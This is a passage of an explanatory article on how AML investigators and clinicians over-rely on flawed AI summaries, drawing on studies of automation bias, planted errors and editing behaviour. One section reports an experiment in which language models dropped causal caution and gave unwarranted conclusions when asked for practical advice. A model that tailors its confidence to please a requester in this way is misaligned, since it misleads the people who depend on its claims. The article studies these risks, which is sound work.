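# Human reliance on flawed AI summaries in anti-money-laundering investigations and clinical notes

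## AML case summaries, clinical notes and what over-reliance on them means

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn a long file into a short text in seconds. Banks have begun to use them in anti-money-laundering (AML) work, where an investigator judges whether a customer's payments look criminal. Hospitals and clinics use them to write clinical notes. A person remains responsible in both settings, as the investigator decides what happens to the case and the clinician signs the note. These uses are safe only if the investigator or clinician notices the model's errors, which depends a good deal on what they can compare the text with.

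### From an alert to a report

Banks in the United States broadly follow the process that FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* sets out for bank examiners. (The FFIEC is the council through which federal regulators agree on how to inspect banks, and the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering.) Monitoring software, an employee or a police inquiry flags unusual activity. An investigator then reads the transactions and the customer file, which records what the bank knows about the customer and what it expects the account to be for, and may also search the news. The investigator writes up conclusions and a recommendation. A final decision maker, either one person or a committee, then closes the case or has the bank file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities.

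A bank does not have to prove a crime to file a suspicious activity report. For transactions totaling $5,000 or more, one ground for filing is that the customer would not normally be expected to make such a payment and the bank, after examining the facts, knows of no reasonable explanation. The decision therefore depends on whether the payments fit the customer, and somebody has to read the information on both. FFIEC accordingly tells examiners to determine whether a bank's decision process considers all the customer information it has. The bank must file within 30 days of detecting the suspicious facts, or within 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

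Models are used at several points in this process. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, describe a system at the Singapore bank OCBC to detect money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. A conventional statistical classifier scores each customer, and a language model turns the ten factors that most influenced the score into a short list of red flags for the analyst. The list explains the score rather than summarising the customer's file, though a hurried reader could take it for a summary. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, propose a broader role for the language model. It receives transactions, customer context and policy guidance, and has to cite its evidence and separate what supports the suspicion from what contradicts it and what is missing.

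AI can also draft the suspicious activity report (SAR) later in an investigation. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) presents a system that drafts SAR narratives for investigators to revise. Nie, Liu and Wang (2025), in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, review similar proposals, in which a person still reviews the text before submission. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, has run a supervised test environment for such tools. HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) counts 15 projects from ten banks in the first round, and the Hong Kong government's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox and examples of proposed use cases* (2024) includes AI-powered suspicious transaction reporting. According to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*, the tests cut the time needed to prepare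 such reports by 30 to 80 percent, but this figure doesn't measure how closely anyone read the drafts.

The narrative is the only part of a SAR that summarises the suspicious activity, so the police officer who opens the report depends on it. By then, a model may have condensed the file, an investigator may have written up the case from the condensed version, and a committee may have based its decision on that write-up, which can leave the officer three texts away from the transactions.

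### From a consultation to a signed note

Clinical work produces a wider range of drafts. Ambient scribe software records a consultation and drafts the visit note. A model can also draft the hospital course summary, the part of the discharge document that describes what happened during the stay. Other tools summarize a patient's chart before an appointment or draft a reply to a patient's message. The clinician reads the draft, may edit it, and then signs or sends it. Other clinicians may then treat it as fact.

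AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, says this changes the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer, the "final filter". It adds that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently.

How well a clinician can catch errors in a draft depends on what the draft covers. A doctor who has just finished a ten-minute visit remembers most of it, and may spot a wrong sentence in the scribe's note without playing back the recording. Memory helps far less with the summary of a nine-day stay that mostly happened on other doctors' shifts, or with the chart of a patient the doctor has never met. Those tasks look more like AML work, where the investigator usually knows the customer only through the file.

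### How a summary goes wrong

Two constructed examples, one from each field, show the main failures.

In the constructed banking case, monitoring software flags a company whose incoming payments have doubled in two months. The company told its bank that it imports ceramic tiles. According to the model's case summary, the money came from building firms, most of it went on to two tile manufacturers in Spain, and the increase coincides with the start of the building season. All of this is true, but the summary omits a $48,000 transfer in the transaction list, sent to a used-car exporter the day after the largest payment arrived. The investigator reads a coherent account of a seasonal business and closes the case.

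In the constructed clinical case, a 61-year-old woman sees her doctor about knee pain and mentions in passing that someone once told her that her blood sugar was a bit high. The scribe's draft describes the knee problem correctly, but under current medication it lists metformin, a common diabetes drug, at 500 mg twice daily. Nobody has prescribed it to her, and neither the recording nor her chart mentions it. The doctor reads the note, sees that the account of the knee matches what she remembers, and signs it.

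The source record is the material that a summary is based on, such as the transactions and customer files in an AML case, or the patient's chart or recorded visit for a clinical note. The metformin is a fabrication, a statement that the source record does not support. Medical papers often call this a hallucination or a confabulation. The missing transfer is an omission, a relevant fact in the source record that the summary leaves out.

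A summary can also distort a fact that is in the record. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo summarise the doctor's notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. One GPT-4 summary gave the result of a bedside test for dizziness as positive when it was negative. Another described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker. At OCBC, Zhang and colleagues found that the language models they tried exaggerated how much a factor had contributed to the risk score, occasionally tenfold.

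Wrong emphasis is harder to spot, because a summary can include every fact, state each one correctly, and still mislead the reader. Suppose the tile importer's summary had mentioned the $48,000 in its last line, after a long paragraph on the building season. Someone checking it against the file sentence by sentence would find no errors.

Williams and colleagues used their own categories for these failures, calling an error an inaccuracy if the original note held the correct value and a hallucination if it did not. Of the GPT-4 summaries, 10% contained an inaccuracy, 42% a hallucination and 47% an omission of something clinically relevant. Only 33% were free of all three. The categories should stay useful for longer than the rates, which should not be applied to current tools. The models are more than three years old, and the most common kind of hallucination, with 15 instances, was the model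 filling in words that the hospital had blacked out for privacy, which would not happen with a live chart.

### Why an omission is harder to see

A doctor who is unsure about the metformin can check the medication list in seconds. The investigator has nothing to look up, because the transfer is missing from her summary. To find it, she has to go through the transactions and decide whether each one belonged in the summary, which is the work the summary was meant to save her. The time needed to find omissions therefore grows roughly with the length of the record, whereas checking what a summary contains takes longer as the summary itself gets longer.

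That difference was manageable in the San Francisco study because the texts were short. The doctors' notes ran to about 800 words and GPT-4's summaries to a median of 235, and Williams and colleagues had excluded the longest notes because they exceeded the older model's input limit. A year of business transactions would be much harder to check against a summary. A citation beside every sentence would expose the metformin error but not the missing transfer.

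Some statements in a summary are also hard to check, even though they look like any other claim. An investigator can confirm "No earlier alerts on this customer" only by searching all the records.

People can also disagree more about what counts as an omission, since someone has to decide that the missing fact was relevant. Pairs of emergency medicine residents reviewed each of the San Francisco summaries, and before discussion they agreed on 95.8% of judgements about inaccuracies, 93.6% about hallucinations and 91.9% about omissions. The gap is small, and these reviewers were looking for errors with the original beside them, so it only mildly supports the argument that omissions are harder to notice. The study did not measure which errors a busy clinician notices, and the argument rests mainly on the structure of the task.

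One senior physician scored every GPT-4 error for potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7. The average was low, at 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or higher, and two of those were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the stroke protocol, and the other left out a measurement of pressure in the eye.

### What counts as over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. AHRQ links it particularly to time pressure and high workload. Over-reliance, which is narrower and easier to count, means accepting AI output that is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right.

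The tendency (automation bias) and the outcome (over-reliance) can occur separately. An investigator who closes a case without opening the file has shown automation bias, but she has not over-relied if the summary happens to be correct. A colleague who opens the tile importer's file, scrolls past the $48,000 and closes the case has over-relied on a flawed summary, even though he looked at the file.

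Verification means comparing a claim in the summary with the source record. Rereading the summary, however carefully, does not count, because an error such as the metformin line still reads well on its own.

Researchers can then put numbers on four things:

- **Over-reliance:** wrong outputs accepted, divided by all wrong outputs.
- **Under-reliance:** right outputs rejected, divided by all right outputs.
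- **Checking:** claims the reader compared with the source record, divided by all claims.
- **Detection:** errors the reader caught, divided by all errors in the claims the reader checked.

Over-reliance can come from checking too few claims or from missing errors in the claims that are checked. If a reader checks a share *c* of the wrong claims and recognises a share *d* of the errors among them, verification catches *c* × *d* of the errors. A reader who checks 30% of the wrong claims and recognises 90% of the errors among them catches 27%, as does a reader who checks 90% and recognises 30%. They need different help, since the first has to open the record more often and the second has to read it better. This formula leaves out errors that a reader spots from memory or because a sentence looks odd. It also excludes omissions, because they are not claims.

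A percentage for over-reliance also means little unless the reader knows whether it counts whole summaries or single errors, and how serious an error had to be. By the strict standard of Williams and colleagues, two thirds of the GPT-4 summaries contained an error, so a clinician who signed all of them would have an over-reliance rate of 100%, mostly because of trivial errors. Counting whole summaries is also difficult when a clinician corrects three sentences and leaves a fourth error in place, because the clinician has only partly accepted the draft.

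Agreement with the AI is yet another measure. Suppose 900 of 1,000 summaries are right and 100 are wrong, and two hypothetical reviewers each accept 920.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right summaries accepted, of 900 | 900 | 828 |
| Wrong summaries accepted, of 100 | 20 | 92 |
| Agreement with the AI | 92% | 92% |
| Over-reliance | 20% | 92% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 8% |

Reviewer A catches most of the mistakes. Reviewer B accepts right and wrong summaries at the same rate and might as well be drawing lots. The agreement figure cannot tell them apart. In general, if a share *e* of outputs is wrong, *O* is the over-reliance rate and *U* the under-reliance rate, then

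agreement = (1 − *e*)(1 − *U*) + *eO*

When the model errs 5% of the time, the agreement rate is only five percentage points higher for a reviewer who catches no errors than for one who catches them all. Agreement is therefore a weaker measure of users' vigilance when the model is more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues report that analysts confirmed 89% of the OCBC system's alerts as money mules. The system shows analysts the model's narrative with each alert, so this is in effect an agreement rate. It may well reflect a good classifier, but it would also rise if the narratives made analysts easier to persuade, and the two effects can't be separated using this figure alone.

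To measure over-reliance, researchers have to know which outputs were wrong, and the surest way is to insert errors deliberately. Studies that do this are much rarer in banking than in medicine, as are studies of the people who read the outputs. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, coded 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation and found that three included evidence from people using the models.

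### Who learns of a mistake

Suppose the tile importer was laundering money. Its owner has every reason to stay silent, and the bank may never revisit the closed case unless the software raises a new alert or someone outside the bank asks about the customer. For instance, a grand jury subpoena should prompt the bank to review the customer's account activity, according to FFIEC. In Hong Kong, a police-led taskforce gives banks the details of suspicious accounts tied to crimes under investigation, and HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026) charts the number of newly shared accounts from 2019 to 2025. These details could show a bank that it had wrongly cleared a customer, but only if the police were already investigating a related crime.

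The closed case may also leave little for a later auditor to examine. In FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau and the banking regulators state that a bank need not document a decision not to file a SAR. If it chooses to, a short statement will do in most cases. (The older advice to document such decisions still stands in the examiners' manual, under a notice that refers readers to the new answers.)

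An analyst who wrongly clears a mule could help train the software to treat similar customers as innocent. Zhang and colleagues train their classifier using the label "innocent" for customers whom investigators have cleared, and they acknowledge that this group includes some undetected mules.

The error in the notes of the woman with the sore knee is more likely to be caught. At her next visit someone may go through her medication list, and she can say that she has never taken metformin. An AML investigator almost never has someone who can correct the record this way. But the patient may end up correcting a different doctor from the one who signed the note, especially after an emergency visit, when the summary goes to a clinician elsewhere and the doctor who signed it may never see her again. Patients are also more likely to catch a drug listed by mistake than a fact left out. One of the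 GPT-4 summaries in San Francisco omitted a concern about a Tylenol overdose, and a doctor who had only that summary would have had no reason to ask about it.

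## Why a reader stops checking a summary that is usually right

An investigator who wrongly closes a case rarely hears about it, so all the summaries seem right to her, including the ones she didn't check. As new alerts keep arriving, even a diligent investigator may start checking fewer summaries. Psychologists explain this change mainly through attention, but weighing the effort of checking against its benefits also explains part of it.

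### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on people working with automated systems and decision aids. Researchers had mostly studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too loosely to notice when it fails. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single explanation for both, centred on how people divide their attention.

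When software takes over part of a job, checking it competes with the remaining manual tasks for a person's limited attention. Complacency appears when people have several manual tasks at once. They tend to focus on those tasks, which stop if nobody does them, while the automated part continues by itself. If the automation then works, or fails without anyone noticing, the person seems to have lost nothing by not checking and has less reason to check next time.

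Case summaries fit this pattern well because they already look finished, while the investigator still has to meet the filing deadline, handle the next alert and answer a colleague's question.

Having only one task may not be enough to keep a reader checking. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, note that most researchers thought automation bias occurred only when people had competing tasks, yet some experiments had found it with a single task. They suggest that the difference may depend on how hard the automation is to verify. An investigator with time to spend on a single case could still trust the summary without checking it if the file is long and disorganised.

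### What the older experiments found

*Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) reviews 74 studies of people using decision aids, including 30 in healthcare and 26 in aviation. The review was also published as a journal article, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011). All the studies predate large language models. The healthcare aids typically marked suspicious areas on scans or interpreted heart tracings.

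Goddard pooled four of the healthcare studies, which were similar enough to combine. People who received wrong advice made the wrong decision 54% of the time, compared with 42% for people who received no advice. In the pooled estimate, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

So most of the people who went wrong with bad advice would probably have gone wrong without it. A raw over-reliance rate includes them, which can make the aid look more influential than it was. How much this matters for summaries depends on the error. No doctor would have invented the metformin, but an investigator reading the raw transaction list might well have missed the $48,000 transfer.

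In four studies that recorded people's answers before and after they saw an aid's advice, participants replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. One of the four also reported the opposite change, with 12% of answers going from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong. Most studies in the review found that the aids improved performance overall.

Goddard also looked for what makes people rely too much on an aid. Heavy workloads and complex tasks generally do, because they leave people less capacity to think the problem through, but the evidence is mixed. In one of her studies, harder trials made people inspect the data more closely. When Lyell and colleagues later varied complexity and interruptions in a prescribing simulation, neither changed automation bias.

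One researcher considers trust possibly the strongest factor when it doesn't match how reliable the aid is. Self-confidence counteracts this trust. Doctors judging skin lesions accepted a computer's advice more readily when they were unsure of their own diagnosis. This leaves AML investigators poorly placed to question a summary, because they usually have no view of their own about the customer.

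Experience with the task usually helps people recognise bad advice, but experience with the tool can make them less likely to notice it. One study found that people monitored a system less well as they became familiar with it. A senior investigator who has used the same summary tool for a year has both kinds of experience, and it isn't obvious which has the stronger effect.

Some studies in the review also found that people monitored a less reliable aid better than a more reliable one, because they did not become complacent. A summary tool that is right 95% of the time can earn readers' trust even though it makes enough errors to matter.

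### Not looking, and looking without seeing

Lyell and colleagues describe earlier research in which people over-relied on automation and followed its wrong advice. Some had consulted less of the information that could have exposed the error. Others had consulted all of it and still missed the error, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing".

The colleague who scrolled past the $48,000 transfer belongs to the second group. Before opening the file, he had read a sensible summary of a tile importer's building season, which may have made every payment look like part of that season's business. A system log would record that he opened the file and scrolled to the end, so a bank that judges reviewers by whether they open files would have considered him careful.

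How an error looks also affects whether people notice it. Goddard reports one study in which users easily dismissed a computer's false alarms because the marked spots differed from those a human observer would pick out. A language model's errors are less likely to stand out in this way. If a summary wrongly lists "Metformin 500 mg twice daily", the entry looks exactly like a correct line in a medication list.

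### When a check is worth the effort

The attention account describes how checking declines. It does not settle how much checking would be sensible in the first place, and for that it helps to write down what a check costs and what it gains. A reader has reason to check a claim when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance, as the reader believes it, that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss if the error stands, and *c* is the cost of checking. (The earlier formula for verification used *c* for the share of wrong claims checked. From here on *v* stands for the share checked.)

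Suppose an investigator believes that 2% of summaries get something important wrong, that going back to the file would reveal the error 80% of the time, and that missing it would cause her about ten hours of trouble. Checking the file is then worth 0.02 × 0.8 × 600 minutes, or 9.6 minutes. She will open the customer profile to confirm a line, but she won't spend 40 minutes on the transactions. Suppose also that the loss to the bank and the victims of the crime is equivalent to 100 hours. By that measure the same check is worth 96 minutes, so she should review the transactions.

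Readers don't explicitly make this calculation, but it shows why they feel pressure to stop checking. In practice, every term except *d* tends to change in a way that discourages checking.

Muddled writing from a colleague suggests careless work. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong, so a reader who treats good prose as a sign of care will set *p*, the believed chance of error, too low. This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, states that fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured text encourages automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

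Okumura's own experiment concerns a related problem: a model's confident tone can depend on how someone phrases the request. He gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, statistical findings that did not justify a causal conclusion. The models avoided drawing one in at least 91.7% of trials when the request was academic, but in at most 18.3% when it was for practical advice. The experiment used business scenarios rather than case files, but an investigator who asks what to do about a customer is also asking for practical advice.

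A reader's own experience can mislead her too. Suppose 1% of summaries contain an error and a careful check finds it 80% of the time. After 50 careful checks, two readers in three will have found nothing, compared with about one in eight if the error rate were 5%. Many of the readers who found nothing will conclude that the tool is better than it is. Once they check less, they are less likely to find errors that might change their minds.

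**The effort of checking.** The effort of checking a claim, *c*, rises with the number of systems and documents a reader has to open to confirm it. Linking each sentence to its source would lower *c*. But the records that take the most effort to check are also the ones people most want summarised, so people use the tool most where they are least inclined to check it.

In the inequality, the loss if the error stands is the loss that the reader feels, and the reader often isn't the person harmed by the mistake. A patient may take the wrong drug, or the victims of a fraud may lose their savings. Goddard found two studies in which making people accountable for their decisions increased vigilance. In a third, imposing accountability made no difference, but participants who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

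A reader who checks less is not necessarily doing anything wrong. If the model improves and the probability of an error, *p*, really falls, some checks stop being worth the time, and it is sensible to drop them. The attention account suggests that she will also drop checks that are still worth making. Checking could decline for either reason, so a decline does not by itself show automation bias.

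### Fewer errors can remain even when readers miss more of them

People sometimes argue that better tools are more dangerous because their users stop paying attention. Whether this is true depends on how many errors are still there after human review, which this section's example calls residual errors. If a tool produces *N* documents, a share *e* of them contain an error, readers check a share *v*, and each check finds an error with probability *d*, then

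residual errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *v* × *d*)

This example uses 1,000 clinical notes and two hypothetical tools. It assumes that each faulty note has one error and that readers are no more likely to check the faulty notes than the others.

| | Older tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an error | 50 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| Share of notes checked | 70% | 30% |
| Errors found when checked | 80% | 80% |
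| Errors caught | 28 | 2.4 |
| Residual errors | 22 | 7.6 |
| Share of errors missed | 44% | 76% |

Readers of the better tool's notes miss 76% of the errors instead of 44%, yet their patients end up with about a third as many wrong notes. Even if these readers stopped checking altogether, only 10 errors would remain, less than half of the 22 that remain with the older tool. An experiment that reported only the share of errors missed would make the better tool look worse.

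In a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, AI support cut the screen-reading workload by 44% while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. However, the screening programme had planned that reduction, which is different from readers quietly cutting back on their own.

The argument about dangerous tools can still be right, most simply when the error rate improves only a little. If the error rate in the example fell only to 3% while checking fell to 30%, 22.8 errors would remain, slightly more than before. The error rate would have to fall below about 2.9% to offset that drop in checking.

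It can also be right when the errors that remain are the serious ones. Suppose 40 of the older tool's 50 errors were trivial and 10 were dangerous, and the better tool eliminates only the trivial ones. Readers would then let 7.6 dangerous errors through, up from 4.4 with the older tool, because they check the better tool's summaries less. The total number of errors they let through would fall by two thirds, but patients would be worse off. This is plausible because most of the errors in the San Francisco emergency summaries were nearly harmless and a few could have caused permanent harm.

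Finally, source records are useful for more than checking a summary. A doctor who opens a chart to confirm a dose may notice an overdue test, and an investigator going through one customer's payments may recognise an account from another case. In the example, readers open 400 fewer records with the better tool, and 14.4 fewer errors remain. If more than about one in 28 of those unopened records would have led to a discovery as valuable as avoiding one error, the missed discoveries outweigh the avoided errors. The residual-error formula leaves these discoveries out, and so does any evaluation that only counts mistakes in summaries.

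### Rare errors are harder to find

The comparison between the two tools kept *d* at 80%, which assumes that people who check are as good at finding rare errors as common ones. Research on visual search gives reason to doubt that. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target that was present in either 50% or 1% of trials. The share of targets missed rose from 7% when targets were common to 30% when they were rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

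According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, this effect occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff as well as beginners, and drivers notice road hazards less often when hazards become rare.

One possible reason is that people who seldom see a target want stronger evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines this shift in a meta-analysis. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributes most of the misses to drifting attention. Either would keep a reader from acting on the right passage even after looking at it.

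The effect of rarity is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways of trying, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. Higher stakes may help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, how often a target appeared affected performance more than the size of its reward did, but people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. This suggests that raising *L* for the reader could offset part of the effect of rarity.

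These experiments used images and scenes, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply to text. Finding an error in a summary is probably harder than finding a weapon in a bag, because a baggage screener knows roughly what weapons look like, while a reviewer doesn't know what form the error will take and has to compare two texts to find it. But unlike a screener looking at a stranger's suitcase, a reviewer can sometimes catch an error from memory, as when a doctor reads that a patient complained of the wrong knee.

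Errors in summaries may also be rarer than the targets in these experiments. If one summary in 100 contains a single wrong claim and each summary makes 20 claims, a reader who checks every claim will find one error in 2,000 claims.

Which cases are rare also depends on the workplace. At OCBC, analysts confirmed 89% of the alerts as money mules, so innocent customers are rare among those alerts. If the low-prevalence effect carries over, analysts there would be more likely to overlook evidence that clears someone than evidence that incriminates them.

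Rarity makes little difference to the better tool's total as long as few people check. If the detection rate *d* fell from 80% to 40%, 8.8 errors would remain instead of 7.6. Rarity matters much more if a hospital responds by ordering staff to check every note. Checking every note would cut the 10 errors to 2 at 80% detection, but only to 6 at 40%, and staff would have to do more than three times as much checking as before.

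## Experiments in which clinicians review AI drafts

The comparison between the two tools assumed that a reader who checks a faulty note finds the error 80% of the time. Clinicians found errors at a much lower rate in one experiment and at a similar rate in another. Much of the difference may be due to how well they already knew the case.

### Four wrong replies among eighteen

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer messages that patients send through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area, according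 to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each physician worked through 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it.

Researchers planted errors in four of the drafts so they could count who caught them. One draft misspelled the name of a drug. Another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days if untreated.

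Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 failed to fix each error. Only five flagged the child's ketoacidosis. On average, physicians missed about two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one corrected them all.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so for each draft, at least four must have edited the text but left the error in. They had read the draft closely enough to want to improve it, and a clinic that treated edits as proof of review would have counted it as properly reviewed.

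Afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them and 75% considered them safe to use. Yet 19 of the 20 had sent at least one reply containing an error, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe. Their opinion is partly understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error and the physicians presumably didn't know what they had missed. But a hospital relying on a satisfaction survey would not have discovered the problem.

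Biro and colleagues suggest that the good drafts made the physicians less vigilant, since complacency grows with reliability. That fits the attention account, but they did not vary the share of faulty drafts, so the study can't test that explanation. The study also didn't include physicians who wrote their replies from scratch. In the older studies that Goddard pooled, 42% of decisions were wrong even without advice, and some of Biro's physicians would probably have made the same errors without drafts. How many would have done so depends on the error. Hardly anyone would have misspelled that drug's name in the same way, but a doctor who had not kept up with the vaccination guidance could easily have written the outdated advice. The two-thirds figure therefore overstates how many errors the drafts caused, although it is a true over-reliance rate.

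*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI models as checkers of clinical notes, points out that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, a quarter to a third of each. This seems to contradict the argument that omissions are harder to notice than false statements, but four errors are too few to compare the two kinds. Portal messages are also short, so a physician can see without searching a chart that a reply ignores a child's symptoms. The difficulty lay in recognising what the symptoms meant, which is a different task from finding a missing transfer among a year of payments.

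### Residents editing summaries of patients they had never met

Length becomes a problem with hospital course summaries. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) examined 100 general medicine admissions to NYU Langone hospitals in New York from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each admission had two summaries, one written by the patient's clinicians and one generated by a tool built into Epic, the hospitals' record system. The researchers left the model's own errors in place and planted none.

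The tool used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 condensed each note in the chart, and GPT-4 combined the results into daily summaries and then into descriptions of day-to-day changes. The final summary drew mainly on those descriptions. Summarizing in stages kept the text within the model's input limit but often put events in the wrong order.

Ten residents, doctors in specialist training, edited the summaries. Each had ten minutes to read a patient's chart, without the discharge narrative, and then three minutes to improve each of the two summaries, which appeared in random order. They did not know who or what had written the summaries. They were instructed to make the text complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations, a term the study also used for other erroneous entries.

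To measure the editing, Small and colleagues counted the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the original into the edited version:

share edited = character changes ÷ length of the longer version

They also used a language model trained on clinical notes to represent the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, and compared the lists from before and after editing. On this measure of semantic change, 0% means the model detected no difference in meaning between the two versions.

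| Average per summary | AI draft | Physicians' text |
|---|---|---|
| Length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Length after editing | 237 words | 207 words |
| Share edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Semantic change | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

The residents changed about 32% of the AI text and 45% of the physicians' text. Most of the difference came from additions, because the residents had more to fill in when physicians had written the summary. The total number of character changes did not differ significantly between the two.

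None of these measures shows whether a resident caught an error. Correcting a test result from "negative" to "positive" takes four character changes, or about 0.2% of a typical AI draft in the study, while cutting a wordy paragraph takes hundreds. A resident who fixes the one dangerous mistake in a summary can therefore appear to have edited far less than one who rewrites a third of it for style and leaves every false statement in.

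Eight attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents, then compared the edited versions without knowing their origin. Two of them judged each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons. They rated the edited AI summaries as more complete, by an average of 3.0 points on a scale from −10 to 10, but the edited physician summaries as freer of confabulations, by about one point. They saw no difference on confabulations in 129 comparisons, preferred the physicians' text in 52 (only slightly in 43 of those), and preferred the AI text in 19.

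The attendings attributed many of the confabulations to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. Small and colleagues did not assess how much harm the errors could have done. The raters gave identical answers only 26% to 47% of the time, depending on the quality they were judging, so a one-point average difference is a rough measure. Overall quality did not differ significantly.

### Did the residents trust the machine?

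The residents changed less of the AI text, and more confabulations remained in it. Automation bias could explain this result, but Small and colleagues list it as only one possible cause, alongside the model's training data, the way the tool processed the notes, the prompt and the study design. In an invited commentary, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) take the remaining errors as a sign that AI drafts could lead people to make more documentation errors than they do now, and they want hospitals to monitor for over-reliance.

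The residents didn't know which text came from the machine, so trust in AI cannot explain why they treated the two texts differently.

Small and colleagues acknowledge that the editors could have recognised the AI's writing. Length was one clue. The AI drafts averaged 282 words with a standard deviation of 31, while the physicians' summaries averaged 226 words with a standard deviation of 135. After a few pairs, a resident might have noticed that one text in each pair was always about the same length.

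Even so, a simpler reason for the lighter editing is that the AI summaries were already closer to the quality standard the residents were editing towards, so they needed fewer additions. The NYU team had spent six weeks refining the AI's prompt to meet that standard. The physicians had written their summaries without it, as running notes during a busy admission.

Residents could also have left more confabulations in the AI summaries without trusting AI drafts more than physicians' texts. Suppose the AI drafts contained two false statements on average and the physicians' texts one, and residents removed half of the false statements from each group. The AI summaries would still contain twice as many errors after equally vigilant editing. Small and colleagues did not count the confabulations before editing, so nobody can calculate the share that residents caught, which is needed to work out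 a rate of over-reliance.

Clinicians may still rely too much on a text, whoever wrote it. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and it reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A resident with three minutes may accept any coherent account of a hospital stay, and the AI's accounts were perhaps easier to accept. Blinding does not rule that out, but it does make special deference to machines a poor explanation for the difference between the two texts.

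The best remedy depends on the cause. A better model would help most if the AI summaries started with more errors, and NYU has since changed its tool. But if the residents lacked the time or knowledge to find errors in either text, a better model would not fix that.

Subramanian and Rosner raise this second possibility, noting that the residents did not know the patients and that ten minutes may have been too short to detect subtle errors. Like AML investigators, the residents knew each person only through the file. This study is probably the closest of the experiments on clinical drafts to investigators' work, though it offers no direct evidence about them.

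### One fabrication and six omissions in Seoul

Emergency physicians at a large hospital in Seoul did better with shorter texts about cases they had already seen. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six physicians wrote discharge notes for the same 50 past cases twice. They first wrote all the notes without AI in a simulated record system. After an hour's break, they received the cases in a new order, each with an AI draft to edit. The drafts came from a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which the team had trained further on medical text and discharge notes. The hospital runs the model on its own computers.

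The researchers then searched the 50 drafts for mistakes. They found one fabrication, a claim that staff had applied a splint and a dressing when they had applied neither. Five of the six physicians removed it, but the least experienced one left it in.

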